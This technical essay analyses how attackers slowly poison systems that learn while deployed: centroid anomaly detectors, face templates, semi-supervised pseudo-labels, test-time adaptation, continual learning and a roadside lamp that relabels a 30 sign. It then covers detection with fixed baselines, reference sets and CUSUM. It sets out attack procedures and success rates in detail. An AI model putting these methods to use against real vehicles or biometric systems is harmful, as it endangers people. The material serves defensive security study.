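A system with an average of 0, a radius of 1 and n = 1,000 accepts a value of 1, which moves the average to 0.001, so the system will now accept 1.001. After 1,000 such steps the average is 1 and the system accepts 2, which it would have rejected at the start. This works only because the system checks each value against the current average. If it used the original average instead, the attacker could never move the average by more than one radius, even if she supplied all the data.

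Displacement measures her progress in units of the acceptance radius:

D = (c_i − c_0) · a / r

c_0 is the original average, c_i is the average after i attack points, and a is the unit vector from c_0 toward the target. A target four radii from the original average needs a displacement of 3, because the system accepts anything within one radius of the new average.

Suppose first that the attacker supplies all the new data. If n stays fixed, every attack point adds 1/n, so

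D = i / n

If the system keeps all past points, n grows by one with each update. The steps shrink to 1/(n + 1), 1/(n + 2) and so on, because each new point is a smaller part of a growing total. Their sum is at most

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

so the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. The table gives the numbers for n = 1,000.

| Displacement | Attack points if the system keeps everything | Attack points with a fixed window |
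|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 650 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,400 | 5,000 |

Keeping all past data makes it very hard for an attacker to move the system far, but hardly hinders small shifts. It also stops the system from adapting to real changes, such as an ageing face, and adapting is usually the reason it updates. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed window as a compromise.

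How far the average moves also depends on how the system makes room for new points. The result i/n is exact if each update removes 1/n of the current average, as in the formula above, and holds on average if the system drops a stored point at random. Many systems would more naturally drop the oldest point, which moves the average further because the oldest point usually lies further behind than the average does. Applying the update rule step by step then gives a displacement of 3 after about 1,670 attack points, instead of 3,000. The journal version of the paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012), treats dropping the oldest point as much the same as removing the average or a random point.

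Dropping the stored point nearest to the new one preserves variety, but in simulations with 100 stored points, displacement still grew in proportion to the number of attack points. It grew faster when each point had more features, and with many features this rule was even less secure than removing part of the average. Image systems typically use long feature vectors, so the rule would probably give them little protection.

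These calculations assume that the attacker knows the model and can produce exactly the vector she wants. With a lamp and a real sign, she may only get close to that vector. Kloft and Laskov faced a similar difficulty with web traffic, because their attack points had to be valid web requests. Their attack advanced at about half the rate of i/n. Even so, with 250 stored points and the nearest-point rule, the attacker never had to replace more than about 35 per cent of the points to get a malicious request accepted.

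### Why a small share sets a limit

An attacker seldom supplies all the data. Suppose that her share is v and that the rest consists of legitimate points which, on average, lie at the original centre. Her points move the average forward by 1/n, in units of the radius. Once the displacement is D, a legitimate point pulls the average back by D/n. The expected change per incoming point is therefore

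[ v − (1 − v) · D ] / n

which is zero when

D = v / (1 − v)

The expected displacement approaches this value but never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts.

| Attacker's share | Limit on expected displacement |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |

With a fixed window, 3,000 attack points were enough to produce a displacement of 3 when the attacker supplied all the data. An attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the data can't reach that displacement with any number of points. Reaching it would require a share of 75 per cent.

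The limit doesn't depend on n. With n = 1,000 and a share of 5 per cent, the average covers 95 per cent of the distance to its limit after about 3,150 incoming points. With n = 10,000 it takes ten times as many. A larger window therefore gives the defender more time to notice the attack, but doesn't reduce how far a patient attacker can eventually move the average.

The formula gives the average result over many possible runs, and a single run with a small window can far exceed it. If n is 10, three attack points in a row move the window's average by 0.3, even if the attacker's long-term share is only 5 per cent. A template built from a few face images could therefore move much further than the table shows.

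A small displacement can be enough if the target lies just outside the accepted region. In the tests on web traffic, 20 types of malicious request lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii beyond the boundary, so by the formula the attacker needed 5.5 to 15.2 per cent of the traffic. To judge whether a limit of 0.05 is safe, a defender has to measure how far the nearest harmful target lies from the boundary.

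### Measuring the share around one sign

Suppose that a fleet collects a million images a month and an attacker controls 1,000 of them, or 0.1 per cent. Applied to the whole fleet, the formula gives a limit of about 0.001, which looks negligible. But suppose that all 1,000 show the same 30 sign under her lamp, and that the fleet has only 667 clean images of that sign. She then controls 60 per cent of the images of the sign, and the limit is

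0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5

which is about 1,500 times as high.

This argument is an inference from the formula, and Kloft and Laskov did not test it. Their model has only one average and no separate places or objects. The inference is strongest when a system stores a separate reference for each sign, as a map might, because clean images of other signs then don't affect that reference. If the system keeps one average for all 30 signs, clean images of the other signs also pull the average back, and the relevant share is the attacker's fraction of the images of all 30 signs.

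A defender should therefore calculate the attacker's share of the images that affect the same reference point. Time of day can matter as much as place. If the system keeps separate references for day and night, and every night-time image of the sign shows it under the lamp, the attacker's share at night is 100 per cent. The formula then gives no limit on displacement, which grows as i/n.

The attacker's share should also be calculated only from images that pass the check. Suppose an attacker supplies 20 per cent of the incoming images and all of hers pass, but a confidence filter rejects half of the clean ones because they are dark or blurred. The system then learns from 40 clean images for every 20 attack images, so her share of the accepted data is 33 per cent and the limit rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

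### When the system starts rejecting clean images

The limit v/(1 − v) assumes that the system always accepts legitimate points, however far the average has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial and later drop it. As the accepted region moves away, some legitimate points fall outside it and no longer pull the average back. The attacker's share of the accepted data then rises, and she can move the average faster.

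The attacker who supplies 60 per cent of the images of the 30 sign might therefore push the displacement well past 1.5. Once the displacement exceeds 1, the system rejects a typical clean image at the original centre. Once it exceeds 2, the system rejects every clean image that it originally accepted within one radius, so the average moves as if the attacker supplied every image. With n = 1,000, the displacement would reach 1 after roughly 2,750 images of the sign, which would be during the second month at 1,667 images a month.

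Kloft and Laskov restore a limit by adding a safeguard. If the share of legitimate points that the system rejects, its false-alarm rate, exceeds a chosen value α, the system returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating for the time being. Provided that the legitimate data is spread symmetrically around its centre, the expected displacement is then at most

[ v + α(1 − v) ] / [ (1 − v)(1 − α) ]

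If the attacker's share is 5 per cent and α is 0.5 per cent, the bound is 0.058, only slightly above the 0.053 given by the simpler formula. It rises to 0.17 if α is 10 per cent. A simulated attack on the web traffic detector suggests that the simpler formula stays accurate when false alarms are rare. For one malicious request, the formula predicted that the attacker would need a share of 15.2 per cent, and the attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16.

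To use this safeguard, the operator needs to know which rejected images were legitimate. The original 30 sign makes that easy to check, but a system that has only its own labels can't check it. If the system has already learned to label the sign as 80, it may confidently accept clean images under the wrong label and record no false alarm.

For cameras, it also matters that the formula assumes clean starting data and legitimate data that stays centred in the same place. If faces age or the seasons change, the average should move, but the formula doesn't separate that drift from drift caused by an attacker.

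### Why a deep network need not obey the limit

A deep network has no single average for the attacker to push and no fixed radius around it. Training changes how the network computes its features, so the same image can end up in a different position in feature space. One image can also have much more influence than 1/n, for example if the developer trains on it many times or the network makes a large error on it.

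Unlike a running average, a network can also learn exceptions. A shift in the average affects every image, so clean images always counteract the attack. But clean images of the 30 sign wouldn't counteract a backdoor that makes a network output 80 only under the lamp, so the attacker might need a smaller share than the formula requires. If she wants the network to output 80 with the lamp off as well, clean images with correct labels do counteract the attack, and she might need a larger share. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether it overestimates or underestimates the share she needs.

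More general bounds exist, but they don't yet cover such networks. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who watches the model as it learns and chooses each new data point in response. They cite earlier work showing that this attacker can do significantly more damage than one who poisons a dataset once, before training. The physical equivalent is an attacker who tests the car's response after each update and adjusts her lamp.

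Let θ be the current state of the model, z the attacker's next data point, θ′ the state after the next update, and ℓ(θ) the harm that the model does in state θ. Bose and colleagues prove that the long-run average harm is at most

max over θ and z of { 𝔼[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ) }

where λ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a long attack, the λ terms from successive steps largely cancel out, leaving the average harm. The expectation 𝔼 takes into account that only a fixed share of the incoming points comes from the attacker.

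The bound applies in principle to any algorithm that learns one point at a time. But to calculate it, the defender has to find a maximum over every possible state of the model and choose a λ that makes that maximum small. Bose and colleagues show how to do this efficiently for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, and leave broader classes of learner to future work. The defender of a network with millions of weights therefore has to rely on experiments, such as those on face templates, pseudo-labels and test-time adaptation.

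### Detectors that proved harder to poison

In experiments for *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to corrupt the industrial-plant detectors mentioned earlier. These detectors were autoencoders, networks that compress a set of sensor readings and then reconstruct them. They raised an alarm when the reconstruction differed greatly from the readings. New readings were used for retraining only if they had not triggered an alarm.

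The attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the network. She wanted it to accept a dangerous false reading, such as a low water level that would make the plant overfill a tank. As with the running average, she fed in readings that moved gradually closer to the target, but she also had to keep the retrained detector from raising alarms on normal data.

On artificial signals, the number of poisoned sequences needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the change and depended strongly on the size of the training set. This resembles the fixed-window result, i = nD. In one set-up, a change of 0.4 in a signal that ran from −1 to 1 took more poisoned sequences than there were training sequences. The direction of the change also mattered, which it does not for a running average. When the detector worked on short overlapping pieces of the signal, the attacker could make false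 readings pass within the normal range, but not significant ones above its peak.

The researchers then used ten attacks recorded at a small water treatment plant. Poisoning could not hide any of them at full strength. When the researchers weakened the attacks, four went undetected, including one that needed no poisoning because it was already below the alarm threshold. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the poisoning for the other three, and halving the alarm threshold was enough to detect the one that needed none.

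*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) largely reversed Kravchik and Shabtai's earlier conclusion that such detectors can't easily be manipulated. The researchers simulated seven attacks on the same plant, using a simple method that moved step by step towards the target. All seven succeeded when the detector examined two time steps at once, and six succeeded when it examined 10, 20 or 30. On artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept any target that its output layer could represent.

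Two of the attacks can be compared fairly directly across the studies, because both studies used a detector that monitored a tank's water level, inflow, valve and pump. The detector in the earlier study resisted even weakened versions of these attacks, but the one in the follow-up accepted both after one or two poisoned sequences. The studies scaled their data differently, and the follow-up created its attacks by altering normal recordings because the true readings during the original attacks were unknown. Neither study shows which difference caused the different results, so extra sensors alone are not a reliable defence.

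Kravchik and colleagues still consider the detectors somewhat robust in themselves, because many attacks needed more poisoned data than there was training data. An operator might notice such a long attack, or natural changes in the plant might undo it. Lowering the alarm threshold, using longer input sequences or running two detectors side by side usually made attacks harder still. For one change in an artificial signal, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences against one detector and 5 against the other, but 62 against both together.

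Both studies used recorded or artificial data, and neither tested a working plant. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that their detectors resisted poisoning because physical laws tie the readings together and because the networks had few parameters. A tank's level, for example, has to fit the flow of water in and out. Neither reason applies well to a camera that reads road signs, since vision networks usually have far more parameters and little else in the picture determines the number on a sign. An attacker who needs more poisoned images than clean ones would struggle against a whole fleet, but might succeed at a sign that few other cars pass.

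## Experiments on vision systems that learn from what they see

A face recognition system that updates its template is closer to the running average than any other vision system that learns in use, because it learns only by storing more feature vectors. The neural network that turns a face into a feature vector stays fixed.

### Faces that shift a template

In an early demonstration, *Poisoning adaptive biometric systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) attacked a simple face verification system that updated its own templates. A carefully designed series of images gradually changed some users' templates, so that the attacker could impersonate one of them or lock that person out.

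This attacker knew the stored template and could feed altered image files straight into the system. Eight years later, in *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic objected that someone with that much access could simply submit a picture of the owner. They designed an attack for someone who has to stand in front of the camera and has only one photograph of the owner. In the white-box version, the attacker also knows the network, the type of classifier and the threshold for updates, but not the images in the owner's template.

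The attacker wears glasses with a coloured pattern on the frame. In slightly simplified form, a program chooses the pattern δ that minimises

‖ f( (1 − M) · x + M · δ ) − f(y) ‖ + V(δ) + N(δ)

Here x is a picture of the attacker, y is the photograph of the owner, f is the network that produces the feature vector, and M marks the pixels that the glasses cover. V penalises abrupt changes of colour, and N penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. As the program works, the attacker's features move from her own face towards the owner's. It saves the patterns from the steps in between, and the attack uses them in reverse order:

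1. The attacker wears glasses that bring her just close enough to the owner for the system to accept her. The system adds this image to the template.
2. The accepted region now reaches a little further towards her own face, so the next glasses can disguise her less.
3. She repeats this until the system accepts her without glasses.

If the system rejects an attempt, the attacker goes back to a stronger disguise. To make rejections rare, she practises on other people's faces to estimate where the boundary between acceptance and rejection lies. The system accepted at least 79 per cent of the images she chose this way.

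The experiment used 1,000 attacker-victim pairs from a public collection of photographs. Each template began with ten images. The system added every image it accepted and deleted none. The table gives the share of pairs in which the system accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The totals of three or ten attempts include rejected ones.

| Network | Compares with the average: 3 attempts | 10 attempts | Compares with the nearest stored image: 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
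|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 9% | 77% | 93% | 95% |
| VGG16 | 19% | 85% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The average moves slowly because it still includes the ten original images. Under the bound for a system that keeps everything, ten attack images can shift it by at most ln 2, or about 0.7, acceptance radii. Most of these attackers must therefore have started within about 1.7 radii of the owner's average. The thresholds were fairly loose, initially letting in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of strangers. A stricter system has a smaller radius, so the same attacker would need more steps. Giving recent images more weight made attacks easier, raising success after three attempts from 9–20 per cent to 55–86 per cent.

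Comparing with the nearest stored image is much riskier, because a single stored attack image can extend the accepted region by up to one radius. The attack succeeded in one attempt for 38 to 61 per cent of pairs.

Nobody else used the system during the simulated attack, so the attacker supplied all the new images. In practice, a phone's owner would unlock it many times between the attacker's attempts. If the system matches against the average of its stored images, the owner's new images should pull the average back toward the owner. If it matches against the nearest stored image, they probably wouldn't help at all, because adding a picture of the owner doesn't remove the attacker's picture from the template.

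The owner would also have little reason to suspect anything, because the system kept accepting him almost as often as before. In an earlier attack that Lovisotto and colleagues cite, the system rejected its owner more than 40 per cent of the time after five attack images and more than 90 per cent after ten. That system started from five images and discarded old ones, so the attacker's images replaced the owner's. An owner who can't get in is likely to enrol again, which removes the attack.

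When the attacker had to design the glasses on a different network, the success rate after ten attempts fell to between 5 and 30 per cent, averaging about 14. In 85 per cent of pairs, no pattern got her accepted at all. In only 2 per cent, the system accepted some images but too few for the attack to succeed, so the attack is comparatively easy once a first image is in the template. This is usually called the black-box result, but she had still practised on the target system with other people's faces. An attacker who couldn't do that would probably do worse.

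Software drew the glasses onto existing photographs, where they covered about 9 per cent of the pixels, and no attack image in this study passed through a camera. The penalties V and N stood in for the effects of printing. Sharif and colleagues had shown that printed glasses can mislead face recognition, but Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that their own attack needs finer control, because each image's exact distance from the template matters. They didn't attack a phone, but they note that Apple's Face ID, as Apple described it in 2017, could add a new image after a successful unlock, which makes its update rule similar to the one they simulated.

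### A chain of images that carries a wrong label

Retraining a network on pseudo-labels lets an attacker corrupt it in a different way. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) studies semi-supervised learning, in which a network starts from a few labelled images, labels the rest as it trains and treats its own labels much as if a person had supplied them. One such method, UDA, uses a label this way once the network's confidence reaches 95 per cent.

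The attacker can add images but can't label them. Suppose that she wants the network to label one picture of a 30 sign as 80. Adding that picture alone achieves nothing, because the network will probably label it correctly. She therefore also adds a series of blends between a labelled picture of an 80 sign, x′, and her target, x*:

x_α = (1 − α) · x′ + α · x*

With α = 0 the blend is the 80 sign, and with α = 1 it is the 30 sign. The wrong label then spreads as follows:

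1. The labelled images teach the network that x′ is an 80 sign.
2. The first blend looks almost the same as x′, so the network labels it 80 too, at first with low confidence.
3. As training continues, the confidence rises until the blend counts as a labelled image.
4. Training on this blend makes the network more confident that the next one, slightly closer to the 30 sign, is also an 80.
5. The label moves along the series until it reaches x*, an unaltered picture of a 30 sign.

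Carlini recorded this in a run with ten classes of everyday objects. The network labelled x′ correctly after about ten rounds of training and began to mislabel x* at round 80. The blends have to be close enough together, especially at the ends of the series. When there were too few near x*, the label spread about 90 per cent of the way from x′ and stopped.

The table combines the results for the most accurate training methods, three on the first two collections and two on the third. Each trial is one complete training run with one target picture.

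| Image collection | Attack images at a share of 0.1% | Successes at 0.1% | Successes at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | about 50 | 17 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | about 600 | 16 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| STL-10 (objects) | about 100 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Overall, the attack succeeded in 67 per cent of runs at the lower share and 91 per cent at the higher. With so few runs, the differences between collections mean little. In a larger experiment of 1,600 shorter runs, the attack succeeded 51 per cent of the time. The success rate depended heavily on the label the attacker wanted, ranging from 25 per cent for "horse" to 85 per cent for labels such as "bird". Carlini could not explain why some pictures were harder to attack.

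The limit for a running average doesn't apply here, because the network could learn an exception for one picture without changing anything else. Its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed the same, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy would miss the change.

The most accurate training methods were the most vulnerable, perhaps because they extract more from the unlabelled images. Adding correctly labelled images helped in some cases. On CIFAR-10, increasing their number from 40 to 4,000 reduced the number of successful attacks on one method from five out of eight to one, but seven out of eight attacks on another method, FixMatch, succeeded with either number of labelled images.

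The attacker in these runs knew at least one of the labelled pictures. When she knew none of them and had a share of 1 per cent, the network mislabelled the target in every run and gave it the label she wanted in half of them. An image in the middle of the series would cross the confidence threshold first, and its label would then spread towards both ends.

One variant of the attack is closer to the case of a fleet that retrains its model regularly. Carlini trained a network on half of the unlabelled images, gave the attacker its parameters, and continued training on the other half. The attacker could then compute a small change to the target that made the current network misclassify it, and start the series from that altered image instead of a distant picture of another class. This worked even better than the original attack, because the label had a shorter distance to spread. It is the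 clearest evidence that misleading the current model can help to corrupt the next one, though it assumes white-box access.

These experiments all used image files, and a lamp on a road can't produce exact blends. Daylight might produce something similar without any effort from the attacker. A lamp's pattern fades as dawn breaks, so cars passing at different times would record a gradual series from the lit sign to the plain one. Nobody has tested whether a label spreads along such a series, and it could spread in either direction. If the fleet has many daytime images confidently labeled 30, that label might spread to the lit images and correct them.

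To count as successful, the attack also only has to make the network mislabel one exact picture, which was part of the training data. An attacker on a road needs the next car to misread the sign too, in a new picture from a slightly different position. Carlini's success rates don't measure how often that would happen.

### Models that adjust while in use

Test-time adaptation has no separate retraining stage. The model receives a batch of unlabelled images, adjusts some of its parameters and then labels the same batch. Many such methods rely on batch normalisation, which rescales each internal value h of the network by

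z = (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that value over the whole batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of this step, the other images in the batch affect how the network processes each one.

In an invented batch of four images with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the last image gets z = 1.34. If an attacker replaces the first two with images whose values are 7 and 6, the mean rises from 2.5 to 5 and the last image gets z = −0.63. The last image's pixels haven't changed, but the later layers of the network now receive a negative number instead of a positive one.

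Wu and colleagues exploited this in 2023 with the Distribution Invading Attack. According to *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), the attack showed that a small fraction of malicious images in a batch can hijack the adaptation. But Wu's attacker had white-box access and could see the other users' images. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su and colleagues, ICLR 2025) sets more realistic limits. Its attacker knows the model as it was before adaptation, which may be public, but can't see other users' images or follow how the parameters change.

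*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) kept those limits and made the attack more selective. Earlier attacks changed the labels of a whole class, which caused a conspicuous jump in how often one label appeared. The new attack aims to change the labels only of images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch. The attacker's own images in the batch prepare the model to respond to the trigger, while a second term in the attack's objective keeps the labels of all other images close to normal.

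In the main tests, the attacker supplied half of each batch of 200 images and could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 levels. The table gives the share of images with the trigger that received the attacker's label. The ranges cover five adaptation methods and two kinds of trigger.

| Image collection | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 3 to 4% | 79 to 96% |
| CIFAR-100-C | up to 1% | 67 to 93% |
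| ImageNet-C | up to 0.1% | 88 to 97% |

The trigger does almost nothing by itself, so the attacker's other images must cause the effect. When her share of the batch varied evenly between 10 and 50 per cent, the average success rate was about 60 per cent. It fell to about 38 per cent when her share was mostly near 10 per cent. A system that used a slowly changing average of the model's parameters cut the success rate to about 13 per cent, but simple changes to the attack images, such as blurring and cropping, raised it again to about 41 per cent.

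Every image in these experiments was a file, and software added the triggers. Nguyen and Nguyen say that a physical object in front of a camera could also be a trigger, but they didn't test this.

They also measured success only when the attacker's images were in the same batch as the targeted images, and they report no later test on clean batches. The results therefore don't establish slow corruption. If the error disappears with the next clean batch, this is a one-off attack that uses the adaptation mechanism. An operator can check whether the error persists by running several clean batches through the model after an attack, without resetting it, and then showing it the trigger again.

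The threat model assumes a shared service that mixes images from many users, not a single car adapting to its own video. At 30 frames per second, a car would record a batch of 200 images in less than seven seconds, so one lit sign could appear in all of them. But the lamp changes only the sign's pixels, whereas the attacker in the experiment could change every pixel of her images. It isn't clear which difference would matter more.

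The error has an obvious way to last if cars send their adapted parameters to a central server. Iftee and colleagues study this arrangement, in which each participant, or client, adapts the shared model to its own images and returns the change. The server combines the changes as

θ_new = θ + η · Σ (n_i / n) · Δθ_i

where θ is the shared model, Δθ_i is the change from client i, n_i is the number of images behind it, n is the total number of images, and η sets the size of the step. If 50 clients contribute equally, one corrupted client has a weight of 2 per cent. Its influence can still reach every client, because they all start the next round from the new model.

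Iftee and colleagues report lasting damage to honest clients in tests on standard image collections. Their attack makes the models worse in general rather than causing a particular wrong label. They also assume that the attacker controls one client, including its images and local training. A person with a lamp controls only part of what some clients see and would have to influence their updates through that alone.

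### Learning a new task and forgetting an old one

A developer may also train an existing model on new material, such as the signs of another country, without keeping all the old images. Networks trained this way tend to get worse at earlier tasks. Continual learning methods try to prevent this. One common method penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for those tasks. Another, generative replay, trains a second network to imitate the old images and mixes the imitations with the new images.

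Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, tried to make such systems forget a chosen task. Their simpler attack takes images from the old task, gives them wrong labels and adds them to the training data for later tasks. PACOL itself leaves all labels correct and makes small changes to images from the new task, so that training on them has much the same effect as training on the mislabelled old ones. In symbols, it looks for altered images x_new that satisfy

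∇L(x_new, correct label) ≈ ∇L(x_old, wrong label)

where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which training on an image would move the model's parameters.

The experiments used sequences of five tasks, and the attacker poisoned only the last two. The table gives the accuracy on the first task for a system with generative replay. The PACOL figures are for an attacker with white-box access.

| Sequence of tasks | No attack | PACOL, 1% poisoned | PACOL, 5% poisoned | Wrong labels, 1% poisoned | Wrong labels, 5% poisoned |
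|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated handwritten digits | 93% | 87% | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| Handwritten digits in pairs | 87% | 72% | 66% | 23% | 4% |
| House numbers in pairs | 71% | 69% | 60% | 36% | 15% |

Accuracy on the newest tasks hardly fell. In the second row, it stayed at about 98 per cent on the last task throughout. On colour photographs of animals and vehicles, PACOL did much less damage, lowering accuracy on the first task from 78 to 76 per cent with 3 per cent of the data poisoned. Attackers without access to the model's parameters often did nearly as well as those with it, but they needed sample images from the old task to build a substitute model.

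The columns on wrong labels are more relevant to the sign under the lamp than PACOL is, because pseudo-labelling would put such mislabelled images into the next training set. An accuracy of 4 per cent is lower than guessing among ten digits would give, so the model had learned wrong answers to the first task rather than simply forgetting it. This is close to a worst case, though, because the later training data contained only imitations of the old task's images and no real ones with correct labels. A fleet that keeps driving past the sign by day would keep collecting real images with correct labels.

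With PACOL, the attacker doesn't have to alter any image of the object she wants the system to misread. A defender could check every image of a sign, find that the attacker had altered none of them, and still have a system that misreads that sign. A person checking the labels would find them all correct. But the attack needs precisely calculated changes to individual pixels, and Liu and Ditzler made those changes in image files. No one has shown that light or print could reproduce them.

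### Objects that become triggers

In a physical backdoor, a real object such as a pair of sunglasses triggers an error that the model learned in training. Attackers usually put the object into some training images and give those images the wrong label. Nguyen and Nguyen cite Wenger and colleagues (2021) for such triggers, including patches or accessories that people wear in front of the camera.

*Biometric Backdoors* describes an attack that uses glasses only to change the template. By the end, the system accepts the attacker's bare face, so the attack is not the kind of backdoor the title suggests.

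Experiments with physical backdoors show that a real object can trigger a learned error, but the attacker normally supplies the wrong labels, so they don't show that she could train the error into a model just by placing objects in front of its camera. In an update loop with pseudo-labels, the current model labels the new training images. If it correctly classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker, the image enters the training data with the right label, and the model learns to ignore the sticker. An ordinary object is therefore unlikely to become a trigger this way unless it already misleads the model.

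A lamp that does mislead the model is a better candidate, because retraining on images taken under it could create the backdoor described earlier, in which the model answers 80 only under the lamp. The attack would then become more reliable with each round. This is an inference, but a related method works on image files. Liu and Ditzler describe earlier work on "false memory formation", in which an attacker adds mislabelled images with a faint pattern to the training data for a later task. The trained model then misreads images from an earlier task whenever they carry the pattern.

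### The experiment that is missing

No one appears to have published an experiment in which projected light or a physical pattern, recorded by a real camera, led to a lasting change of label in a deployed vision system. Researchers have tested the steps of such an attack separately.

| Link | Closest evidence | Did the attack images pass through a camera? |
|---|---|---|
| Light makes the model misread a sign | An infrared lamp produced the attacker's label in 162 of 163 frames of one drive | Yes |
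| The system accepts misleading images and learns from them | Face templates and pseudo-labels | No |
| The error remains when the attacker shows an unaltered image | The system accepts the attacker's bare face, or mislabels the original target picture | No |
| The error spreads to other devices | Shared models that adapt in use | No |
| A vehicle acts on an error that it has learned | None | – |

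The evidence for the first link is a physical demonstration. The evidence for the next three comes from experiments with image files, which show that the learning methods are vulnerable but not that someone at the roadside could exploit them. The idea that the links would work together is an inference, but a plausible one, because a confidence filter lets confident mistakes through.

The experiments on files may make corruption look easier than it would be on a road, because the attackers chose exact pixel values and, in several cases, few or no clean images of the same object counteracted theirs. The experiments may also make corruption look harder. Carlini's original attack had to start from a correctly labelled picture and move the label a long way, whereas a lamp can make the current model produce the wrong label from the first night.

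A team could settle much of this on a closed site with a camera and its own model. It would film one sign on several nights with the lamp on, add different proportions of clean images, let the model label everything, retrain it, and then test it on new footage of the sign with the lamp off. Retraining changes some answers even without an attack, so the team would also need a control model, retrained on the same number of images of the sign without the lamp. A third model, retrained on images of the sign under plain white light, would show whether the lamp's pattern matters or any bright light has the same effect.

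## Detecting slow corruption

Most monitoring is designed to detect sudden change. The operator compares today's accuracy, confidence or mix of labels with recent values, and an alarm goes off if the difference is large. An attacker who corrupts a system slowly may never trigger the alarm, because each day's change is small.

### Why a moving baseline misses a slow shift

Suppose that a system updates itself every day and that its operator tracks one score, such as the model's average confidence in the label 80 on images of the 30 sign. Let x(t) be the score on day t, counted from its original level in units of its normal day-to-day standard deviation. The operator compares it with a moving baseline b, which follows the data with weight w:

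b(t) = b(t − 1) + w · [ x(t) − b(t − 1) ]

Let g(t) = x(t) − b(t − 1) be the gap between the day's score and the previous baseline. If an attacker raises the score by s every day, then

g(t + 1) = (1 − w) · g(t) + s

and the gap stops growing at s/w. With s = 0.02 and w = 0.05, it settles near 0.4, so an alarm set at three standard deviations never fires. After a year the score has moved by 7.3 standard deviations and the gap is still 0.4.

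This calculation ignores random variation. If the daily scores are normally distributed, the alarm fires by chance about once every 740 days without an attack and about once every 215 days during one. An operator would probably dismiss such a rare alarm as noise.

Operators use moving baselines to keep seasonal changes from setting off alarms, but a moving baseline also absorbs an attack as gradual as the change of seasons. A fixed baseline, measured during a period the operator trusts and never updated, keeps the whole shift visible. In this example, the score would reach the three-deviation limit on day 150. But winter would set off the alarm too, unless the operator measures the score on images that don't change with the weather.

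### Rerunning the same images on every version

To detect slow corruption, the operator can collect a fixed reference set of checked images with known labels, keep it out of all training and updating, and run every version of the model on it. Because the images stay the same, any change in the answers comes from a change in the model.

The operator should break the results down by class and by site. Suppose the set holds 10,000 images, of which 1,000 show a speed limit sign reading 30, and 50 of those show the one sign that an attacker has been lighting. If the model has learned to classify all 50 as 80, accuracy falls by half a percentage point overall, by 5 points for the class and by 100 points for the site.

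Developers should also compare each version with an early trusted one, not only with its predecessor. A rule that tolerates a loss of one point per release would let a model with monthly releases lose half a point each time, or six points in a year, because the baseline moves with every release.

To judge a small difference, the operator can count the images that only one of the two versions gets right. If the versions are equally good, each of these images is as likely to favour the old version as the new one. Suppose there are ten such images at one site, and the old version gets nine of them right. The chance of a split at least that bad for the new version would be 11/1,024, or about 1 per cent. But with 1,000 sites, about ten would fail a 1 per cent test by chance, so a flagged site needs a second test on other images. The images should also come from separate passes.

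A reference set can only reveal errors on the kinds of image it contains. In Lovisotto and colleagues' template attack, reference images of the owner and of random strangers would have revealed almost no errors, because the system had learned to accept only one additional face. This also weakens Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, which relies on a rise in false alarms. Lovisotto's team adds that a face recognition system usually has no spare verified images of its owner to measure such a rise.

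For the road sign, a set of clean daytime images would miss a backdoor that works only under the lamp. So the set should show important signs at night, in glare and under added light, though it can't cover every possible trigger. When the authorities replace a sign, someone has to remove the old images and check the new ones by hand, because a set updated automatically from the camera is open to the same attack as the model.

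### Adding up small changes

A shift too small to notice on any one day can still be obvious over a month. The cumulative sum procedure, CUSUM, adds up the daily excess over an allowance k:

S(t) = max( 0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k )

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. As *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) explains in a review of the method, subtracting a constant each time keeps the sum from growing without limit in normal operation. This version looks for a rise, and the operator can run a second one for a fall.

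With k = 0.25 and h = 5, the same shift of 0.02 a day, measured from a fixed baseline, leaves S at zero for the first 12 days because x stays below k. On day 13, x is 0.26 and S is 0.01. The following days add 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and so on, so S is 0.01 · m² after m more days, counting from day 12. S passes h on day 35, when m is 23 and the score has moved by only 0.7 standard deviations.

The next table shows when each detector fires, ignoring noise. With the moving baseline, CUSUM adds up the gap g(t) instead of x(t).

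| Detector | Baseline | Shift of 0.02 a day | Shift of 0.01 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-deviation limit on single days | Moving | Never | Never |
| Three-deviation limit on single days | Fixed | Day 150 | Day 300 |
| CUSUM | Moving | Day 71 | Never |
| CUSUM | Fixed | Day 35 | Day 57 |

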